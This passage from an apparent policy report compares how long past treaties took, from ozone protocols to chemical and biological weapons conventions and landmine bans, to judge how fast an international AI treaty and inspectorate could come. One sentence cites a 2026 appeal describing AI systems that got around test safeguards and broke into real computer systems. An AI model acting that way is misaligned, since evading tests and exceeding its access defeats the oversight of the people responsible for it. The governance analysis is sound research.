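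The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) decided in May 1981 to start work on a treaty. Negotiators first met in January 1982 and finished the Vienna Convention in March 1985. It committed members to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures", but left limits on particular chemicals to later agreements called protocols. A treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves binding detail for later is called a framework convention. Governments had tried but failed to agree on CFC limits in time for Vienna.

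Formal talks on a protocol opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986, and 24 countries signed it in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It came into force on 1 January 1989. The original schedule, in UNEP's *Article 2*, froze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Later meetings made the schedule much stricter, and rich countries had to stop making CFCs at the start of 1996, except for a few essential uses and for supply to developing countries.

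The protocol has no inspectors and relies on each government to report its own production and trade, which makes its oversight much weaker than the nuclear inspections. A committee of member governments began reviewing compliance in 1990 and can recommend action to the full meeting of members. It handled its first formal cases of non-compliance in December 1995, a year after Russia gave notice that it would break the rules.

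| Measure | Alarm | Start of talks | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention | 1977 | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | None of its own |
| Montreal Protocol | 1977 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1990, using governments' own figures |

On these dates the protocol took about ten years from alarm to signature and thirteen to working oversight, which is slower than most of the nuclear agreements. The signature came six years and four months after UNEP's 1981 decision. Most of the drafting came before the nine and a half months of formal talks. When delegates met in December 1986, they worked from the *fifth* revised draft, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986). Governments starting an AI treaty without an existing draft should therefore plan on closer to six years than to nine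 months.

### Why the formal talks were short

The Vienna Convention helped even though it was not yet in force and only seven countries had ratified it by December 1986. At the Vienna conference, governments had also passed a resolution to reopen talks on CFCs, with 1987 as the target for a binding protocol. European industry opposed this, according to Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). The resolution also called for a workshop on the costs and effects of possible controls, so experts had compared the main options before the diplomats met.

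CFCs were also fairly easy to count. Canada and Sweden wanted to limit emissions, which are hard to measure because an old refrigerator may leak for years. Limiting production was simpler because a few companies, nearly all in rich countries, made almost all CFCs.

The European Community wanted to limit only the production of CFCs. Robert Reinstein, an American trade negotiator, explained the problem with this in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST). Europe exported about 40% of its CFCs. If it made 100 tonnes and had to halve production, it could keep all 50 remaining tonnes at home. Its own supply would fall from 60 tonnes to 50, while its foreign customers would lose their entire European supply. The United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a European official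 agreed that the only solution was to limit both. Neither had permission to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

American industry accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before the talks began. It had commercial reasons to prefer a treaty. Without one, the courts would probably have forced the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). DuPont, the largest producer, was also working on substitutes, while its British rival ICI did not have any yet. Benedick notes that the protocol's targets could not be met with the best technology available in 1987, and credits the treaty with making research into substitutes profitable. Companies then found replacements sooner and more cheaply than predicted.

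The American position nearly collapsed anyway, because several members of Reagan's cabinet questioned the science and opposed cuts beyond 20%. In May 1987 the president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 990,000 deaths in the United States, with benefits around a hundred times the costs. They also found that a further 30% cut looked worthwhile. Reagan approved the stronger position on 24 June, less than three months before the signing. The final 50% cut was a compromise between the eventual cuts of up to 95% that the Americans had first suggested and the automatic 20% cut that the Europeans had offered.

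### Trade limits and the Multilateral Fund

A country outside the protocol could have kept making cheap refrigerators with CFCs and taken customers from countries that had switched. To prevent this, members agreed to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. UNEP's *Article 4* also required them to list products containing CFCs, later ban imports of those products from non-members, and study whether to restrict products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. A non-member could avoid the bans by proving that it followed the same limits.

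Reinstein said the aim was to show countries such as South Korea that they wouldn't profit from staying out. The threat was credible because the members included most of the world's rich consumers, and he recalled that they never had to carry it out.

Poorer countries also needed a reason to join. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem". The 1987 text gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, as long as their use per person stayed low. In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1996 governments agreed to add $466 million to the fund.

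Even with these incentives, universal membership took until September 2009, twenty-two years after the signing. But the protocol could enter into force with eleven ratifications, provided those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.

### How members tighten the limits without ratification

Under the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules, an amendment to a protocol needs ratification by two-thirds of its members and binds only those that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure, called adjustment, for chemicals it already covers.

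Panels of experts first review the science, the available technology and the costs. Any proposal to change the limits must reach members at least six months before they meet. Members try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the original rules, that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption. The UN then notifies every member, and six months later the new limits normally bind all of them, including any that voted against them.

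Members agreed on adjustments in June 1990, November 1992 and December 1995, and each set took eight to ten months to come into force. The first replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the second brought the deadline forward to 1996. Including the notice period, a change takes at least about fourteen months from proposal to effect.

Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which is much slower. In October 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. UNEP's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists 169 ratifications as of 31 October 2025, so more than two dozen members were still not bound after nine years.

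### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

In May 1985 three British scientists published a paper reporting that early-spring ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. History.com's *Discovery of Antarctic ozone hole announced* describes the Montreal Protocol as a direct response to that paper and later studies. A United Nations handbook (2018) credits the paper and research from the 1970s with prompting both ozone treaties.

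Part of this cannot be true, because governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, and the resolution setting 1987 as the target for a protocol, two months before the paper came out.

The negotiators relied mainly on forecasts for their scientific evidence, not on the ozone hole. Benedick recalls that most scientists saw the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had also shown no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. In April 1987 modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, and tested nine possible levels of control. Their models gave very similar results, and predicted that a true worldwide freeze on CFC emissions would keep ozone loss below 2% by 2050. At the negotiating session later that month, West Germany's delegate admitted that science had not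 yet established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and harm to health. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that he argued for acting anyway because proof would probably come too late.

The delegates knew about the ozone hole. UNEP's deputy director mentioned it when he opened the first session, and Argentina's delegate was worried about ozone loss so close to South America. Reinstein remembered it as one of the big events affecting the talks. The hole probably made governments more willing to accept deep cuts, but the process and its deadline already existed.

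Scientists confirmed the cause of the ozone hole after the protocol was signed. An expedition was taking measurements over Antarctica while negotiators finished the text in Montreal. About two weeks after the signing, its scientists reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, established that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the hole, and also found ozone losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont's chairman had refused earlier that month to stop making CFCs, as NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* notes, but the company reversed its position three weeks later.

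The hole therefore had a clearer effect on the later cuts than on the original treaty. The models used in 1987 had failed to predict the hole, so they had probably underestimated future losses too. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect on ozone before it passed a threshold and the hole appeared. New studies also showed that merely stabilising the chlorine would make the hole permanent.

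### What an AI treaty could copy

The lack of a substitute is a strong reason to doubt that AI could follow the same path. A refrigerator maker wants a gas that cools and has little reason to care which one, but an AI company wants more capable AI, and that capability creates the danger. A treaty could still make safer methods more profitable, but a company or government that wants the most capable system won't accept a weaker one as a replacement.

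The military stakes are also much higher for AI. In the ozone talks, they were mostly limited to halons, related chemicals used in aircraft fire extinguishers. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to protect military use of halons, and the 1987 text only froze halon consumption from 1992. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States and China each want a strategic advantage and cannot trust each other to limit military uses of AI. It adds that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Trade limits would also be less useful, because a treaty without the United States or China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers.

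These objections apply to reaching an agreement, whereas the adjustment procedure is for keeping one up to date. Suppose a treaty required companies to declare every training run above a certain amount of computing power. As algorithms improved, smaller runs would become just as dangerous, so the threshold would have to fall. With Montreal's procedure, members could lower it for everyone without ratifying each change. Fourteen months might be too slow if AI research kept accelerating, but negotiators could choose shorter notice periods.

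Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a framework convention for AI, which Singapore has also proposed at the UN. They warn that many such conventions have been ineffective, and want this one to include specific obligations from the start on issues where countries already agree. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare treaty texts in advance because they think agreement may become possible only after a crisis.

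The voting rule would be harder to copy. In 1987 the consumption requirement made it difficult for many small users of CFCs to outvote the large ones. An equivalent rule based on computing power would probably let the United States block any change alone, since it hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers. In 1990 the ozone treaty's members replaced the requirement with one for separate majorities of developing countries and of all other members. Under that rule the United States could lose a vote on its own AI industry, so it might refuse to join.

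## Conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions

Military interests played only a small part in the ozone talks but were central to four treaties that each ban a whole class of weapon: the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Governments signed the biological, landmine and cluster munitions treaties within four years of the first proposal for each, and none of these three has inspectors. The chemical convention has inspectors, but they started work seventeen years after the talks opened.

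### A quick ban on biological weapons

After the Second World War, governments discussed biological and chemical weapons together and made little progress. In August 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says helped end the deadlock. Britain submitted a draft treaty in July 1969. That November President Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme, and in March 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that a single treaty ban both kinds of weapon. The two countries presented identical drafts on 5 August 1971. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972, two years and nine months after the British draft, and came into force in March 1975.

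The final text was weaker than the British draft, which would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged biological attacks. Under the superpowers' version, a government that suspected a breach could consult the other members or complain to the Security Council, where the suspect might have a veto. Britain at first refused to sponsor this version, according to a newspaper headline listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*.

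The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the programme's true size only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, says only that the programme "supposedly" closed that year.

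### The failed inspection protocol

According to the introduction to Mathews's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*, several governments regretted the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification as soon as the talks ended in 1971. A serious attempt to add it began only at the end of the Cold War. In 1991, members asked technical experts to study the options, and a negotiating group started work in January 1995.

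By spring 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 210 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant sites, such as vaccine plants and biodefence laboratories. A new organisation would have made a limited number of random visits to those sites and investigated suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said that no redrafting would fix it. Because the group worked by consensus, the rejection ended the talks.

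The United States objected that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats, and that visits would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection has a sound technical basis. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium in a plant with the plant's records, but bacteria multiply. A country could keep a small vial of them, grow enough for a weapon in a fermenter that had made vaccine the week before, and then clean the tank, leaving inspectors nothing to count.

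Even so, the Soviet case suggests that visits would have had some value. American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 under a private arrangement between the three governments. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, including a chamber for testing explosive devices. Their hosts denied having a weapons programme, but the visitors left more convinced that it existed. A large programme needs buildings and equipment that are hard to explain, although a small one may not.

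Other governments besides the United States also stood in the way of the protocol. Iran and some other developing countries wanted Western countries to relax export controls on biological equipment in return for accepting it, and several governments had worked to weaken the visits. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues blame the failure on major powers generally and say that many of the same powers now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons. Prior (2026) reports in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention had 189 members in November 2026 but still no independent inspection body.

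### Twelve years of talks on chemical weapons

In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022) counts about twenty years of discussion between the biological treaty and an agreed chemical one. Negotiations in a dedicated working group began in March 1980. In the doctoral thesis *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, Moss (2001) concludes from the records that delegates treated a ban as something of an academic exercise until Iraq used poison gas extensively against Iran. In March 1984, UN experts confirmed that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used. That is a reasonable date for when delegates became alarmed, four years after the talks began.

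In April 1984 the American vice-president, George Bush, presented a draft that allowed "challenge inspections", in which inspectors could go to any site at any time, with no right of refusal. The United States and the Soviet Union did not yet allow even routine inspections of each other's weapons, and Smithson's *Still Rudderless* calls the proposal revolutionary. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed the draft, which nevertheless became the basis for the negotiations.

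On 6 August 1987, the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. Two months later, diplomats toured a Soviet chemical weapons base, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States now had to consider foreign inspectors at its own secret sites, and it softened its position. In July 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a version of the inspections that gave the inspected country more control.

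Under the final rules, the host of a challenge inspection gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team lands. It can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site, and it may cover equipment or papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The organisation's council can also stop a request it considers frivolous if three-quarters of its members agree within twelve hours. After a quarter of a century, nobody had requested a challenge inspection, possibly because governments fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

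Routine inspections would have to cover private factories as well as military stores, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. Chemical companies accepted the aim but feared that inspectors would use visits for industrial espionage. Moss explains that a company has only a short time to profit from a new process before competitors catch up.

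Negotiators dealt with this partly by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The strictest controls apply to chemicals with almost no civilian use, and lighter ones to those that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors also planned to use a chemical analyser in what they called "blinded" mode. The software compares a sample with a library of weapons-related compounds and reports only the matches, so it doesn't reveal the rest of the company's recipe. This limits inspectors to what is in the library. At the end of 1997 the library held less than a tenth of the relevant compounds, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, is the convention's inspectorate.)

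Trial inspections showed what would work. In February 1989 American officials spent three days inspecting a private chemical plant, and the Soviet Union and other countries then ran similar trials. When Britain dismantled a pilot plant that had made the nerve agent sarin, it found traces after some twenty years and two rounds of steam cleaning. Finland organised tests in which laboratories looked for nerve agents or their decay products in samples of soil, water, paint and concrete. No laboratory missed a chemical that was present, though some reported chemicals that weren't. Moss also found that the chemical industry was much more supportive than governments had expected, and that governments should have involved it earlier.

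Procedure also slowed the negotiations, because the conference in Geneva met for only about six months a year and any member could block a decision. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks under mutual inspection. Moss regards this agreement as critical. In May 1991 President Bush gave up the American claim to a right to retaliate with chemical weapons and urged the conference to sit continuously until it finished. Moss estimates that at its usual pace the conference would not have finished before 1996.

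The chairman, Adolf von Wagner of Germany, also found a way around the consensus rule, which normally let a single government block a text. In 1992 he produced a complete draft and proposed that it could be changed only by consensus, so a single government could now block only changes to it. The conference adopted the convention that September, and 130 countries signed it in January 1993.

### Four years of preparation and a fast start

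The Chemical Weapons Convention would come into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, which Hungary provided in October 1996, nearly four years after the signing. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission in The Hague was building the inspectorate by writing manuals, training inspectors and buying equipment. It also had to negotiate a lease with a developer who was reluctant to let a building to a tenant outside the reach of Dutch law. Inspectors needed UN travel documents with twice the usual number of pages to fit all their visas.

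By one count, the commission could not recommend any decision on 33 of its 39 assigned tasks. Moss calls the slow ratification a fortunate accident, because negotiators had badly underestimated the work. Some had proposed that the commission wait for the 35th ratification before starting. Moss thinks the commission would then probably have been unready when the treaty took effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997, and the first inspection missions began 33 days later, on 1 June. By the end of the year, the OPCW had completed 125 inspections in 22 countries. Its inspectors had watched the United States destroy 735 tonnes of chemical agents and components, about 2% of the American stockpile.

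Members' paperwork was much slower. Only 31 of 87 countries declared their chemical activities within the required 30 days. Exporters and importers reported different figures for about nine in ten of the declared transfers of chemicals on the second and third lists. The United States did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and by June 1999 it still hadn't declared its commercial plants, so inspectors could not check them. Smithson also describes an early American inspection where the team had brought the wrong plug adapter. Its hosts refused to lend it one or let it buy one nearby, because neither would be officially approved equipment. Working oversight began in June 1997 for declared weapons sites, but years later for American industry.

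The OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed the last munition from any member's declared stockpile on 7 July 2023 in Kentucky. The Chemical Weapons Convention had set a deadline of April 2007.

A state may not declare all its stockpiles, as the IAEA had discovered in Iraq. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The inspectorate's first team reached Damascus on 1 October, less than six weeks after the attack, and by the following year the inspectorate had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. President Assad's government nevertheless kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons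 found in Syria*, 2026). By September the new government had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Koblentz warned in October that the United States had stopped funding such work.

### How Canada and Norway avoided the veto

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties came out of frustration with the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Its talks on landmines ended on 3 May 1996 without a ban. That October, Canada hosted a conference of governments and campaigners in Ottawa. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, used the closing speech to invite every government to return by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Most delegations had no warning. Austria supplied a draft, and negotiators finished the text in Oslo on 18 September 1997. According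 to The Canadian Encyclopedia, 122 countries signed it that December, fourteen months after the Ottawa conference.

Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in the summer of 2006 had raised alarm, and the consensus talks were again failing. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo committed to a treaty by the end of 2008. Governments adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008 and, according to ReliefWeb, 94 countries signed it in the first week of December, just over twenty-one months after the Oslo meeting.

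Wan and colleagues attribute the result to four departures from the usual procedure. First, governments agreed on the goal before negotiating, and Norway had invited only those already willing to accept a binding treaty, so they argued about the terms of a ban rather than whether to have one. Second, a deadline made delay visible. Third, the rules allowed voting, so no single government had a veto. Fourth, campaigners and aid organisations took part alongside diplomats, and in the landmine talks they included people injured by mines.

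Removing the veto mattered in Oslo in September 1997, when the United States asked for exceptions to the landmine treaty, including one for mines in South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States announced that it would not sign. Under a consensus rule, they would have had to accept the exceptions or go without a treaty. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States preferred separate talks on cluster munitions that would recognise the weapons' military usefulness.

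Neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty has an inspectorate. Members report on their own stocks, and campaigners publish an annual review of who is complying. The landmine treaty's members can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but such missions are a far weaker check than the chemical convention's routine inspections.

The bans have still had effects. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and Wan and colleagues argue that using cluster munitions now damages a country's reputation. Russia and Ukraine used them anyway, and the United States sent them to Ukraine in 2023. It's also hard to keep a defensive weapon banned when the most threatening neighbour never gave it up. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty.

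| Measure | Alarm | Start of talks | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | None |
| Biological inspection protocol | 1991 | January 1995 | None | None | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1984 | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997, mainly at weapons sites |
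| Mine Ban Treaty | December 1993 | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | None |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | August 2006 | February 2007 | December 2008 | August 2010 | None |

We use the date of the British paper as the alarm date for biological weapons because no single event prompted the talks. For landmines, we use the date when the UN General Assembly called for a halt to exports.

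### Speed, verification and the great powers

These treaties suggest that governments can have speed, verification or the participation of the great powers, but not all three at once. The biological convention was quick and included the superpowers, but had no verification. The chemical convention was slow, but it had verification and, within months of taking effect, included all the great powers. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties fit this pattern less neatly, because governments gave up both verification and the participation of the great powers to gain speed.

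The Cold War also delayed the chemical convention, but the convention is still the best test of whether verification itself takes so long. The Soviet Union conceded on challenge inspections seven years and five months after talks began. Finishing the text took another five years, and getting inspectors to work took almost five more. So even after both superpowers had accepted intrusive inspections in principle, nearly ten years passed before inspectors started work. If full-time talks had halved the time spent finishing the text and nothing else had changed, inspectors would still have started more than seven years after the Soviet concession.

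Governments could probably overlap more of that time by hiring and training inspectors while diplomats were still negotiating, though they would risk wasting the money if the talks failed. Syria's case shows how much faster the process goes once an inspectorate exists.

The biological convention is a discouraging precedent for trying to save time by signing a ban first and adding inspections later. Its members didn't open talks on inspections until nearly twenty-three years after the signing, and those talks failed. Once the ban existed, governments that disliked inspections could refuse them without giving up the treaty.

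Wan and colleagues recommend the Oslo method for autonomous weapons. They accept that it would not bind the largest military powers at first, but expect its standards to spread. Moss argues that a chemical weapons convention without the superpowers would have been ineffective because they could have ignored any sanctions. Moss's argument seems to apply better to an AI takeoff. A landmine ban protects civilians in any country that stops laying mines, even if Russia never joins, but a limit on the most capable AI would achieve much less without the United States and China.

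## The Council of Europe treaty on AI and the proposals for a United Nations one

The United States has signed the first binding treaty on AI, but China has not. The treaty, known as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024 and is still not in force. A group of about twenty governments has called for an international institution for AI, and the United States and China have agreed to hold talks with each other.

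### Five years to a signature

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's governments set up a committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. That is a reasonable date for when governments became alarmed about AI, although they worried more about discrimination, surveillance and privacy than about AI escaping human control. A second committee began negotiating the treaty in 2022. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the first governments signed it on 5 September. The talks took about two years, much less than those on chemical weapons, but the negotiators did not have to design inspections.

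Ratification has been slower. According to the Council of Europe, the treaty takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. The EU isn't a Council member, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are members. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name, but fifteen other Council members have, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If enough signatories ratified in mid-December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, seven and a half years after the first committee.

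Governments have little reason to hurry to join the convention, because countries that stay out face no penalty. Members of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, by contrast, threatened to restrict trade with countries that didn't join.

### What the negotiators gave up

All 46 Council of Europe members took part in drafting the treaty. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists the other participants as the EU, five observers (including the United States, Canada and Japan) and six other countries, including Argentina and Israel. US participation gave the treaty a chance of covering the country with most of the leading AI companies, but it also meant that the text had to be one the US could sign.

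The hardest argument was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States and several allies wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a country chose otherwise, while the European Commission wanted companies included. Under the compromise, the treaty's obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government must address the risks but can choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to these companies, and the EU will do so through its own AI Act. Ukraine has instead chosen to take "other appropriate measures", which its government can decide.

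The other large concession was on security. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. The treaty does not cover national defence.

The exemption for research and development is less prominent but may matter more in a takeoff. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a legal framework for the entire lifecycle of AI systems. But the treaty does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that keeps its best model in-house and uses it to design the next one could argue that the model is still in development, and the treaty might then not apply to it until the company released it.

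These concessions won an American signature under President Biden on the day the treaty opened for signature. But the United States has not ratified it, so for now the other governments have a weaker text without American participation.

The treaty provides little international oversight. Each member must have a domestic body that can supervise compliance independently, and must report to a conference of all members within two years of joining. The conference can discuss those reports and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone. Even with entry into force in April 2027, the first reports might not arrive until spring 2029.

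| Measure | Alarm | Start of talks | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | September 2019 | 2022 | September 2024 | Not yet | None |
| UN framework on AI risks | September 2026 | Not yet | None | None | None |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | May 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026, in outline | No date announced | None planned |

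The alarm date for the UN framework is the General Assembly's opening week in 2026, when 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The alarm date for the US–China channel is the summit at which the two presidents agreed to hold talks.

### Four appeals in nine weeks

Finland and Norway issued the first appeal, on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real computer systems. Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries signed it at launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States,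 China, Britain, France, India or Japan.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, but don't specify who would require it. They ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Signing the document doesn't oblige anyone to act, or even to open negotiations. Press reports overstated it when they described it as a call for binding international oversight.

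Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further and named a legal form, telling the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) compares this to the UN climate convention. Balakrishnan did not want a halt to AI development, which he thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake had already made impossible. Singapore has not offered a draft, so governments do not yet have a text to amend. Türkiye's president also asked for a common legal framework.

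The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed, and fewer governments signed it at first. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only five of September's twenty countries signed the longer text that day. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day, and two weeks later President Macron of France put the total at 18 heads of state and government. Neither published list includes the United States or China. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI signed, but Google and Meta did not, nor did any Chinese company.

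The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The Council of Europe's treaty mostly exempts that stage of development. Developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a company decide that it isn't appropriate. Governments promised only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version from the day before leaves it out. Neither version sets a deadline or penalty, or creates a body to check whether signatories keep their promises.

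At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He wants countries to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is mainly a request for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. A Secretary-General can't oblige governments to negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing for talks.

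A year is enough to agree on a declaration but probably not a treaty. The ozone negotiators finished their formal talks in under a year, but they started from an advanced draft, and even governments that had already agreed to ban cluster munitions took twenty-one months. Guterres's framework has neither a draft nor an agreed goal. The next obvious UN meeting is the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. It is a forum for discussion, and governments would have to give it a new mandate before it could draft a treaty.

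### An IAEA for AI

The institution proposed in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal resembles one that OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023. They wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Guterres said in June 2023 that he was open to the idea. Balakrishnan also named the IAEA as a model, along with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

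The ITU and the IAEA do very different jobs. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and sets technical standards so that telephone and data networks can work together. Countries follow the standards without inspections because their equipment would otherwise be less useful. Through an ITU for AI, countries could agree on what counts as a serious incident or how to test for dangerous abilities, but it couldn't find out whether a company was hiding a training run. An IAEA for AI would have to be able to find that out, so it would need rights of entry, which governments are reluctant to grant.

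The nuclear comparison also has a technical weakness. Stolen uranium shows up as a shortfall in a plant's accounts, but copying a model removes nothing that an inspector could find missing. An AI inspectorate would probably have to count chips instead and check what they were being used for, which depends on hardware still in development.

At the IAEA's pace, an AI agency first proposed in September 2026 would open in 2030 and send out its first inspector around 2035. If a takeoff has already begun, that is too late for a five-year one and near the end of a ten-year one. A body that only set standards and convened governments could start much sooner.

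### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risks issued at a summit in Britain in November 2023. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither text includes a way to check compliance.

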